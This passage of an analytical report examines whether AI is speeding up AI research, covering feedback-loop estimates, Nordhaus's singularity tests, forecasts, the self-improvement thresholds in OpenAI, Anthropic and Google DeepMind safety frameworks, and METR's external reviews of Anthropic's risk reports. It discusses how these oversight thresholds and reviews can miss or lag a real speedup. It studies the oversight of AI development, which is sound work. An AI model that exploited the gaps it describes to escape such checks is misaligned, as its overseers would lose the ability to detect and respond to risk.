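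(loop strength) + (training compute bought with revenue) + (research compute bought with revenue) > 1

They have not yet estimated the full sum, but a rough calculation shows how much revenue could matter. They report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If the 14-point yearly rise in the ECI caused all of this growth, each point raised revenue by about 8%. If compute purchases are also proportional to revenue, the training term is about 0.51. With a return to research of one and Redwood Research's weight of 0.45 for compute, the research term is about 0.23. Adding the loop strength of 0.31 from the earlier calculation, where a fourfold uplift applied only to labour, gives a total of 1.05. This is just above the threshold, and about 70% of it comes from revenue.

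This total is probably too high, because revenue also grows when more people start using existing models. Investors, rather than customers, have also paid for much of the companies' spending. The total still shows that AI companies could sustain an acceleration while AI's direct contribution to research remained fairly weak. If revenue stopped growing, two of the three terms would disappear.

### Patterns across the indicators

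The table shows what each process would probably look like across several development cycles. *Ordinary scaling* means people improve the methods at a steady rate while the company buys more compute. The column for recursive self-improvement describes a loop strong enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in staff or chips.

| Indicator | Recursive self-improvement | Ordinary scaling | Growth spurt | Tuning to benchmarks |
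|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for a fixed capability | Falls faster and faster | Falls at a steady rate | Falls faster, then slows | Falls on familiar tests, much less on new ones |
| Compute for the newest model | Rises if savings are reinvested | Rises | Rises if savings are reinvested | Changes little |
| Length of a cycle | Shortens, unless staff use the time for a better model | Depends on chips and staff | Shortens, then stops | Changes little |
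| Capability gained per year | Keeps speeding up | Speeds up only if spending does | Speeds up, then slows | Speeds up only on targeted tests |
| AI's contribution to research | Grows, and bottlenecks keep easing | Need not grow | Grows in some tasks, then stalls at the rest | Grows less than scores suggest |
| Gain in the next cycle with equal staff and chips | Larger than the last, at equal cycle length | Same or smaller | Larger at first, then smaller | Small on new tests |

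The compute used for the newest model is nearly useless for distinguishing these processes, because it can rise in most of them. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability distinguishes them better, especially if researchers measure it on tests that developers have not seen. The measurement in the last row is the most informative, because keeping staff and chips equal rules out a growing budget as the explanation, but outsiders have no such measurement for a leading company.

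An early growth spurt looks like a lasting acceleration on every indicator. The best way to tell them apart early would be to list the work that AI still can't speed up and estimate how much time and compute it takes. If that work already accounts for half of the cycle and AI is not getting better at it, the acceleration will probably end soon.

Real companies will also show a mix of these patterns. A developer might buy more chips, tune its models to public tests and get substantial help from AI in the same year. The table is therefore more useful for estimating how much each process contributes than for identifying a single one as the cause.

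### Nordhaus's tests

Economists have faced a similar problem in judging whether AI is about to transform the whole economy. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined the singularity as the time when economic growth exceeds 20% a year, and proposed several tests for it. As in Whitfill and Wu's model, whether growth keeps accelerating depends on the elasticity of substitution. If computers and software can easily replace labour, they make up a growing share of the inputs to production, and because the economy can produce more of them, growth keeps accelerating.

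Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed amount of labour, an elasticity of 1.25, and technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year. Growth was modest for decades, then became extremely rapid after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model* notes that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. The growth comes from capital slowly taking over production, so a researcher who looked only for faster innovation would miss it.

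A rise in productivity growth would fit the theory, but Nordhaus pointed out that it could have many other causes, so he also tested for changes more specific to the mechanism, using American data up to about 2015.

| Test | Result | Estimated time until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to one | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | – |
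| Capital receives a rising share of income | Positive | About 100 years |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio slowly fell | – |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | Negative | – |

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods with rapidly falling prices. Across 89 categories since 1929, they had shifted slightly away from such goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

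The two positive results show why a trend in the right direction is not enough. In the simulation, growth reached 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. The actual share was about 40% and rising by roughly half a percentage point a year, so it would take until about 2100 to reach 80%. This date assumes that the share keeps rising at a steady rate, although the theory being tested predicts that other quantities will accelerate as it rises. The estimate is therefore more useful as a measure of how far the economy was from that threshold than as a forecast of when it would reach it.

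Nordhaus (2021) published a later version in an economics journal. According to a forum summary, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, it added tests of whether capital was becoming very cheap and whether wage growth was accelerating. Neither test supported the claim that a singularity is approaching. One commenter objected that the approach relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about technological change.

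Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has updated and extended Nordhaus's tests. It uses 12 indicators, partly so that the lab's conclusions don't depend too much on any one of them, according to an earlier version. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests and dropped the other three. It rejected the ratio of capital to output because it's unclear which way the ratio should move. The ratio might rise while companies build machines that can't yet automate much, then fall once those machines produce much more. The compute used for the newest AI model has the same weakness, since recursive self-improvement could push it either way.

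The lab compares each indicator with the range expected from its behaviour before 2020, centred on its 2010 level. A value in the top 20% of that range counts as at least mild evidence of a transformation, and one in the top 5% counts as strong evidence. If nothing had changed, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators should reach at least the mild level by chance. Six did in July 2026. The evidence was strong for capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, and mild for interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of information technology.

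Even so, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Both strong indicators were continuing long-running upward trends, and growth in output and productivity looked normal. The 12 indicators also overlap, so six positive results are less surprising than they would be if the indicators were independent. These results are weak evidence about recursive self-improvement, because a narrow acceleration inside a few AI companies might take years to affect national statistics.

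### Sceptics and those who expect rapid compounding

Most participants in the 2026 debate agree that AI helps to improve AI, but they disagree about whether this help can overcome the growing difficulty of research. Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it can't yet, and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.56 in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. The 0.2 figure matches the earlier recalculation with Kwa's estimate of uplift.

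Naam also argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace of progress. Suppose a company's research effort must triple each year to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, but the contribution from staff and chips only doubles. AI then has to supply the remaining 1.5-fold increase each year. AI's share of the research would rise and staff would truthfully report large benefits, but progress would not speed up. Naam still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

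Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less sceptical. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years. By this he meant that AI makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months by making much better use of a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. For that to happen, the loop must continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fades. Erdil thinks the existing evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in this, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

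Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, put the probability above 50%. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, unless companies slow down substantially, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He expects this faster research to remove current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data. Kokotajlo therefore treats the data bottleneck as a research problem that AI can solve, whereas Erdil includes the supply of real data among the fixed resources in his definition.

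Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, also thinks that rapid compounding could come soon. Speaking for himself in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have capabilities that people would struggle to compete with. If so, narrow training is less of an obstacle to broad capabilities than sceptics think. Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if METR had found that AI progress had doubled. Revenue and progress can diverge for a while, but a long divergence would weaken the feedback loop, because revenue pays for chips.

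Progress in mathematics persuaded some people that research could accelerate quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030, after earlier thinking it was at least most of a decade away. He considers what AI's success in fields where answers are easy to check implies for AI research. The comparison is strongest for tasks such as making training code faster, where a computer can measure the improvement in minutes. It is weaker for deciding which new kind of model to develop, because testing the choice may require an expensive training run.

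Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, predicted at least a year of rapid progress but argued that self-improvement would not lead to a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from past returns to research that an explosion is plausible, because feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the research. This is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, since strong returns to research labour help little if experiments limit progress.

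Cunningham and colleagues collected forecasts that vary widely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast concerns a different event, since an AI system could build its successor without effective compute growing three times as fast.

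Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small disagreements about acceleration can produce very different dates for superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence requires another 60 ECI points and progress starts at 15 points a year. At a constant pace, it arrives in four years. If the pace doubles every year, it arrives in less than two. If the pace falls by a third every year because ideas become harder to find, the total gain never exceeds 37 points. After three months, the model in the fastest scenario would be only about half a point ahead of the model in the slowest, too small a difference for the ECI to measure reliably.

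## How AI companies turn the indicators into thresholds

AI companies have to decide in advance how large a speedup calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each defined this threshold in a safety framework, a public document that describes which capabilities the company considers dangerous and how it will respond to them. The three thresholds share some indicators but differ so much that a company could cross one while remaining far below another.

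### Three definitions of a dangerous speedup

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a Critical level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generational improvement in AI models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, achieved in four weeks. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

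Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold that the company can cross in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is for its pace of progress to reach twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. This doubling counts only if automation, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly caused much of it and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

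In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which would take three years at the old rate. With Redwood Research's labour exponent of 0.55 and no extra experimental compute, that would require a labour uplift of about 7.4, so researchers could become four times as productive without taking the company over the threshold.

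The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for accelerating AI research and another for automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The table compares the parts of the three frameworks that concern the pace of progress.

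| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Expected pace or fastest earlier sustained pace, whichever is higher | Historical rates, with no dates |
| Pace | Five times as fast | Twice as fast | "Substantially" faster |
| Time | Wall-clock time per generational improvement | Progress per year | Not specified |
| Cause | The model causes the improvement | AI plausibly accounts for much of it | Use of the model speeds up progress |
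| Persistence | Several months | No minimum, but further acceleration must seem likely | Not specified |
| Hardware | No condition | More compute must not be the main cause | No condition |

None of these definitions uses the amount of compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, although this is one of the better indicators of whether progress comes from improved methods or larger budgets.

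The choice of baseline can matter as much as the multiple. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, described the speedup as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. If progress in that period was 6 ECI points a year, the rate for non-reasoning models, the old threshold was only 12 points a year, less than the 14 a year that the best models have gained since September 2024. The current baseline includes the faster progress that followed the first reasoning models, so doubling it takes about 28 points a year. In April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it meant double the pace of progress in capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers.

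*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold is too high, and estimates that about three years of progress would accumulate before OpenAI crossed it. At five times the 2024 pace, seven months of research would indeed bring almost three years of progress, while three months would bring 15 months of progress. The essay also objects that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or say how many months count as "several". It proposes halting when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. That rule would be clearer, but in May 2026 METR's tasks could reliably measure time horizons only up to 16 hours. A time horizon also measures what a model can do, and does not show how fast its developer is progressing or why.

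### A growth spurt and a shortage of chips

Suppose a company starts with the growth rates in Anthropic's example. With the slope of 6.5 used earlier, its models gain 14.3 ECI points a year. None of the models can replace the company's researchers, so the company can cross a threshold only if progress is fast enough.

In the first case, AI raises efficiency growth to 27-fold for one year, which doubles the gain to 28.6 points. Then a bottleneck ends the faster growth, and the gain falls back to 14.3 points. Anthropic's definition has no minimum duration, so a company using it would probably cross the threshold during that year. But if its staff saw the bottleneck coming, they could judge further acceleration unlikely and conclude that the company had not crossed the threshold. Even if everyone agreed on the measurements, the answer would depend on a forecast.

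The same spurt would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold, which requires five times the old pace. If generational improvements are proportional to ECI points, that is 71.4 points a year, which takes about 59,000-fold growth in effective compute. A spurt that strong would cross the threshold once it had lasted several months, even if it ended soon afterwards.

In the second case, AI raises efficiency growth from threefold to ninefold, but a chip shortage stops training compute from growing. The models still gain 14.3 points, the same as before. Without AI they would have gained only 7.1, so AI has doubled the pace of progress even though capability scores are rising no faster.

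Anthropic's July revision excludes this case. Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep offsetting the help from AI, progress may well continue at the same pace. That is reasonable if the shortage lasts, but the shortage could end suddenly. Suppose AI has raised efficiency growth to 27-fold a year while compute stays fixed. The company gains 21.4 points a year, 1.5 times the old pace. If new data centres then let compute grow threefold a year again, the gain rises to 28.6 points, and the company reaches the doubled pace Anthropic requires without any improvement in its AI's research ability. Anthropic's definition covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes, so the company could count planned chips in advance.

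| Case | ECI points per year | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's threshold | Google DeepMind's acceleration level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year spurt at twice the pace | 28.6, then 14.3 | Crossed if further acceleration seems likely | Not crossed | Probably crossed |
| One-year spurt at five times the pace | 71.4, then 14.3 | Crossed if further acceleration seems likely | Crossed | Crossed |
| AI doubles the rate of efficiency gains; compute frozen | 14.3 | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
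| AI triples the rate of efficiency gains; compute frozen | 21.4 | Not crossed, unless the company expects more chips | Not crossed | Unclear |

The second case would show up in the compute needed to match last year's best model, which would fall faster than before even though capability gains had not sped up.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it discusses whether it has crossed its thresholds. In February 2026, it concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

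METR objected that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model had a small sample and overly coarse answer options, and that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. Anthropic planned corrections, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to account for them, still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

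Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered the models the company had on 15 July, a week after the revised threshold took effect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

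The disagreement centred on Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

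Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty. 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of two, and no indicator of AI progress is that precise. If a company's best estimate were 1.9 with a standard error of 0.3, the true value would still have about a 37% chance of being above two. Anthropic's policy does not specify how confident the company must be that its pace has doubled. It does use a plausibility standard for the cause of the doubling, so a company could apply the same standard to the pace and treat 1.97 as a crossing.

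The two sides may also have been measuring the speedup against different baselines. The pace of progress can be compared with what it would be without AI or with what it was before, and the two comparisons give the same result only if everything else has stayed the same. In the example with frozen compute, AI doubles the pace by the first measure and leaves it unchanged by the second. Since July, Anthropic's threshold has required the second kind of speedup, so a public report would be clearer if it gave both figures.

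Anthropic has handled a similar uncertainty more cautiously. In February, it determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, instead of relying only on such judgements. If a similar rule covered near misses, less would depend on whether an estimate was 1.97 or 2.03.

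In the August report, two indicators also diverged. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic described as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 the general skills a public model would need. If companies build specialised models for their own research, an index of general capability will underestimate how much those models help, and a threshold based on that index may miss the improvement.

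By November, Anthropic was closer to acknowledging that it had met the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the company's filing for a stock market listing, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's separate estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites lower figures from Anthropic's documentation, with a speedup of at least 1.5-fold in the document for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold in the one for a Haiku model.

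Crossing the threshold would not require Anthropic to stop developing models. The company has committed to delaying development if three conditions hold: it has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold; there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one; and it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also obtain an external review if a risk report covers such a model and redacts information that readers need to judge the risk. However, this review is mandatory only after Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold, unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests one. METR's August review shows why this is a weakness, since the point in doubt was whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

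Reviews also take time. METR published its assessment 16 weeks after the date that the August report covered. If the company's rate of progress had doubled, it would have made more than seven months of progress at the old rate in those 16 weeks.

### Data that would settle the question

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and the quality of human oversight. They argue that the metrics are most useful together, because each can make up for weaknesses in others. The data that Cunningham and colleagues request relate more closely to the strength of the feedback loop. The table lists the data from both groups that would best show whether AI is causing several indicators to improve together.

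| Question | Data needed | Proposed by | What companies have published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are gains coming from better methods or larger training runs? | Growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each company | Cunningham and colleagues | An upper limit of 10²⁶ operations for most of Anthropic's 2026 models |
| Have staff and chips grown enough to explain the gains? | Number of researchers, and how compute is divided between uses | Chan and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues | Growth in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding agents |
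| How much does AI add to research? | Randomised trials, and the share of technical advances that AI produced | Chan and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues | Staff surveys, code counts and success rates on research tasks |
| What will limit the next cycle? | How researchers spend their time, and how much more progress extra staff or chips would bring | Chan and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues | OpenAI's figures on agent use in each phase of research |

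The second row would be the easiest to fill. Chan and colleagues think companies can track the number of researchers and the distribution of compute relatively easily. These figures could show that ordinary growth in staff and chips was too small to explain an acceleration. The distribution of compute would also help estimate the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers, a number missing from Cunningham and colleagues' spending method.

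Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking the capital share, the proportion of research spending that goes to equipment such as chips rather than to staff. It should rise if AI takes over work from people. But it also rises when a company buys more chips for ordinary training runs, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what the chips are used for.

Figures on inputs can rule out some explanations, but measuring what AI contributes would take a trial, which Chan and colleagues expect to require much more effort. The most useful trial would compare teams that have equal staff and chips but use successive models. Repeating it with each new generation would show whether the models' contribution was growing. If the company also recorded how researchers spent their time, it could see whether people were becoming a bottleneck in choosing experiments or checking results.

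Some of these figures are commercially sensitive. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, and mention industry-wide totals as one option for data such as the distribution of compute. Totals would protect individual companies but would not show whether the indicators move together within any one company. If one company's efficiency rose while another's development cycle shortened, the industry's figures would show both changes even though neither company had experienced both.

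A company could instead publish ratios between its own successive models. For example, it could report that a new model needed 40% of its predecessor's compute to reach the same score, after a development cycle with 1.3 times the staff and twice the experimental compute. Such ratios would suit the thresholds, which depend on rates of change, and would not reveal the methods or the absolute size of a training run.

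## The 2026 assessment of Anthropic as a test of the indicators together

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine many internal figures that outsiders lack. METR's assessment of 5 November is the best opportunity so far to see whether the indicators moved together inside one company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the current speedup. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

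### What METR examined

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw separate metrics for pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that they didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so they relied on the company's records of those models' scores.

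METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The team does not seem to have been looking for a large effect. Mowshowitz notes that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

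Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on the question. The check could have helped explain the speedup, because a company that moves compute from safety research to capabilities research can improve its models faster without help from AI.

### How much faster capability grew

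METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. At the new rate, scores rise about as much in one year as they previously did in 23 months.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its analysis, for example by assuming a different spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data alone give little reason to prefer 1.9 to a figure somewhat above or below it.

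The range is even wider when converted into gains in algorithmic efficiency. In the example from Anthropic's policy, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress becomes m times as fast, effective compute grows by a factor of 9^m a year. If training compute still grows only threefold, efficiency has to grow by a factor of 9^m / 3.

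| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Implied growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 | 22-fold |
| Its 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 9-fold to 157-fold |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 4-fold to 195-fold |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 7-fold |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 27-fold |

The bottom of the range would mean that almost nothing has changed. There is reason to doubt the top, because it would mean that efficiency is growing several times as fast as in even the highest outside estimates. METR's overall judgement of about twofold also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team agreed with that judgement, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised by figures nearer 1.3 or 3.

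### What unreleased models add

The public models alone could also mean that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up, perhaps from one unusually large training run, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue to rise along the steeper line. Including them also raises the estimated speedup to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with a Haiku model.

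METR dated each model to when most Anthropic employees gained access to it. This puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline, so the varying gap between internal use and public launch doesn't affect the dates.

The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits the data well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. The slope becomes 1.69 times as steep if the change begins ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give staff time to benefit from it. A one-off jump could therefore explain part of METR's 1.9, but the pace would still have changed substantially.

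There may be less evidence that the faster pace will last than the number of unreleased models suggests. Two of these models have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the current 29 points a year. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same pre-trained models, in which case they are not separate generations.

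### Why including other developers lowers the estimate

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This kind of index estimates model ability and test difficulty together, so adding other companies' models can change the gaps between the scores of Anthropic's models.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. In that case, 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their high scores would then make the tests look easier than they are, and the lower figure would understate Anthropic's recent gains.

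Epoch AI's tests of models on ordinary work give some support to the second explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 did much better on them than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two had similar benchmark scores. But these were a few tasks from one employer. A stronger test would be to give several companies' models new problems and check whether scores fell less for Anthropic's models than for the others.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but questions the cause. On the public index, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so both may have benefited from the same invention, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at different times. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's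 speedup, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

This is a serious alternative because it explains a doubling without recursive self-improvement, using a cause that has already produced another doubling. But it is incomplete, because reinforcement learning had already raised the scores of Anthropic's models between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, well before the break. The argument therefore requires a later and much larger expansion of reinforcement learning. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but it claims that AI accounts for most of the speedup that remained a year later. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

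### Training compute and research compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its figures are not public, but a rough calculation shows why it could be confident even with imprecise data. If efficiency had kept growing threefold a year, making progress 1.9 times as fast would have required training compute to grow about 22-fold a year instead of threefold. Even a 1.4-fold speedup would have required sevenfold growth. Growth that fast would be obvious in the company's records and hard to reconcile with the low training compute that Kaplan later disclosed.

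dprkay suggests that METR may have meant only that training compute did not start growing faster. That would still allow for one unusually large model, such as Mythos Preview, followed by smaller ones. Mythos Preview was much better than Claude Opus 4.7, which came out at almost the same time, and a difference in training compute would be an easy way to explain the gap.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's formula, which weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. If both grow by a factor of K, research becomes K times as fast, and 55% of the gain (in logarithmic terms) comes from labour. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Multiplying this by 0.55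 gives 44% for AI, leaving 36% for the additional chips.

Tadepalli's argument would also make METR's result easier to reconcile with lower estimates of uplift. With Redwood Research's constants, doubling the pace of progress takes a 5.3-fold labour uplift if research compute stays on its old trend. If research compute also rises to 2.5 times its trend, Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift is enough.

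The argument's weakness is that its conclusion about what Anthropic did rests on what Anthropic had reason to do. Chips for experiments have to come from customers, training runs or new purchases, and each option has a drawback, so a company might not be able to expand its experiments as fast as its researchers' productivity grows. It is also unclear how to count any chips Anthropic bought because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test. AI would be a cause of the purchase, but the chips would still be an outside input when judging whether progress can keep speeding up without outside inputs.

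### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR's figure of about 80% is a subjective guess that METR calls substantially uncertain. It is AI's share of the speedup, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase. Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the true speedup is 1.4, the same share makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected.

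The interviews suggest that AI might have had this effect by making experiments quicker to implement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two, and that they now try far more. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The speedup therefore came mainly from AI helping people do research.

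Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup to credit to AI. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring. One thought it was probably the biggest factor, and the other ranked it among the top two. A third researcher favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic staff reported that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this result as very loose evidence. In METR's earlier survey of technical workers, a threefold gain in speed corresponded to a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of the work. If the same relationship held at Anthropic on a logarithmic scale, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean about a twofold to fivefold gain in value.

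### Bottlenecks in the coming year

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and no sign of strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so only fragments of the reasoning are public. The interviews suggest that writing code limits the number of experiments less than it used to. The early signs of autonomous work suggest that AI may also begin to take over tasks that people still do.

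This is weaker than a finding that no bottleneck exists. In the earlier example of a growth spurt, progress sped up for more than 14 months before the part of the work that AI could not improve became the main limit. An observer halfway through that period would also have seen no bottleneck. If Tadepalli is right, the only reason experiments don't limit Anthropic may be that it keeps adding chips, and the acceleration would then depend on whether it can keep adding them.

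### The indicators one at a time

METR wanted to learn whether the growth of Anthropic's capabilities had accelerated and how far AI was responsible. It did not design the assessment to test every indicator of recursive self-improvement, and the public evidence on these indicators is uneven.

| Indicator | What the public can see | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for a fixed capability | Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress | Probably falling faster, since capability sped up without faster growth in training compute |
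| Hardware for the newest models | METR's conclusion, without the figures | Training compute not growing faster than before |
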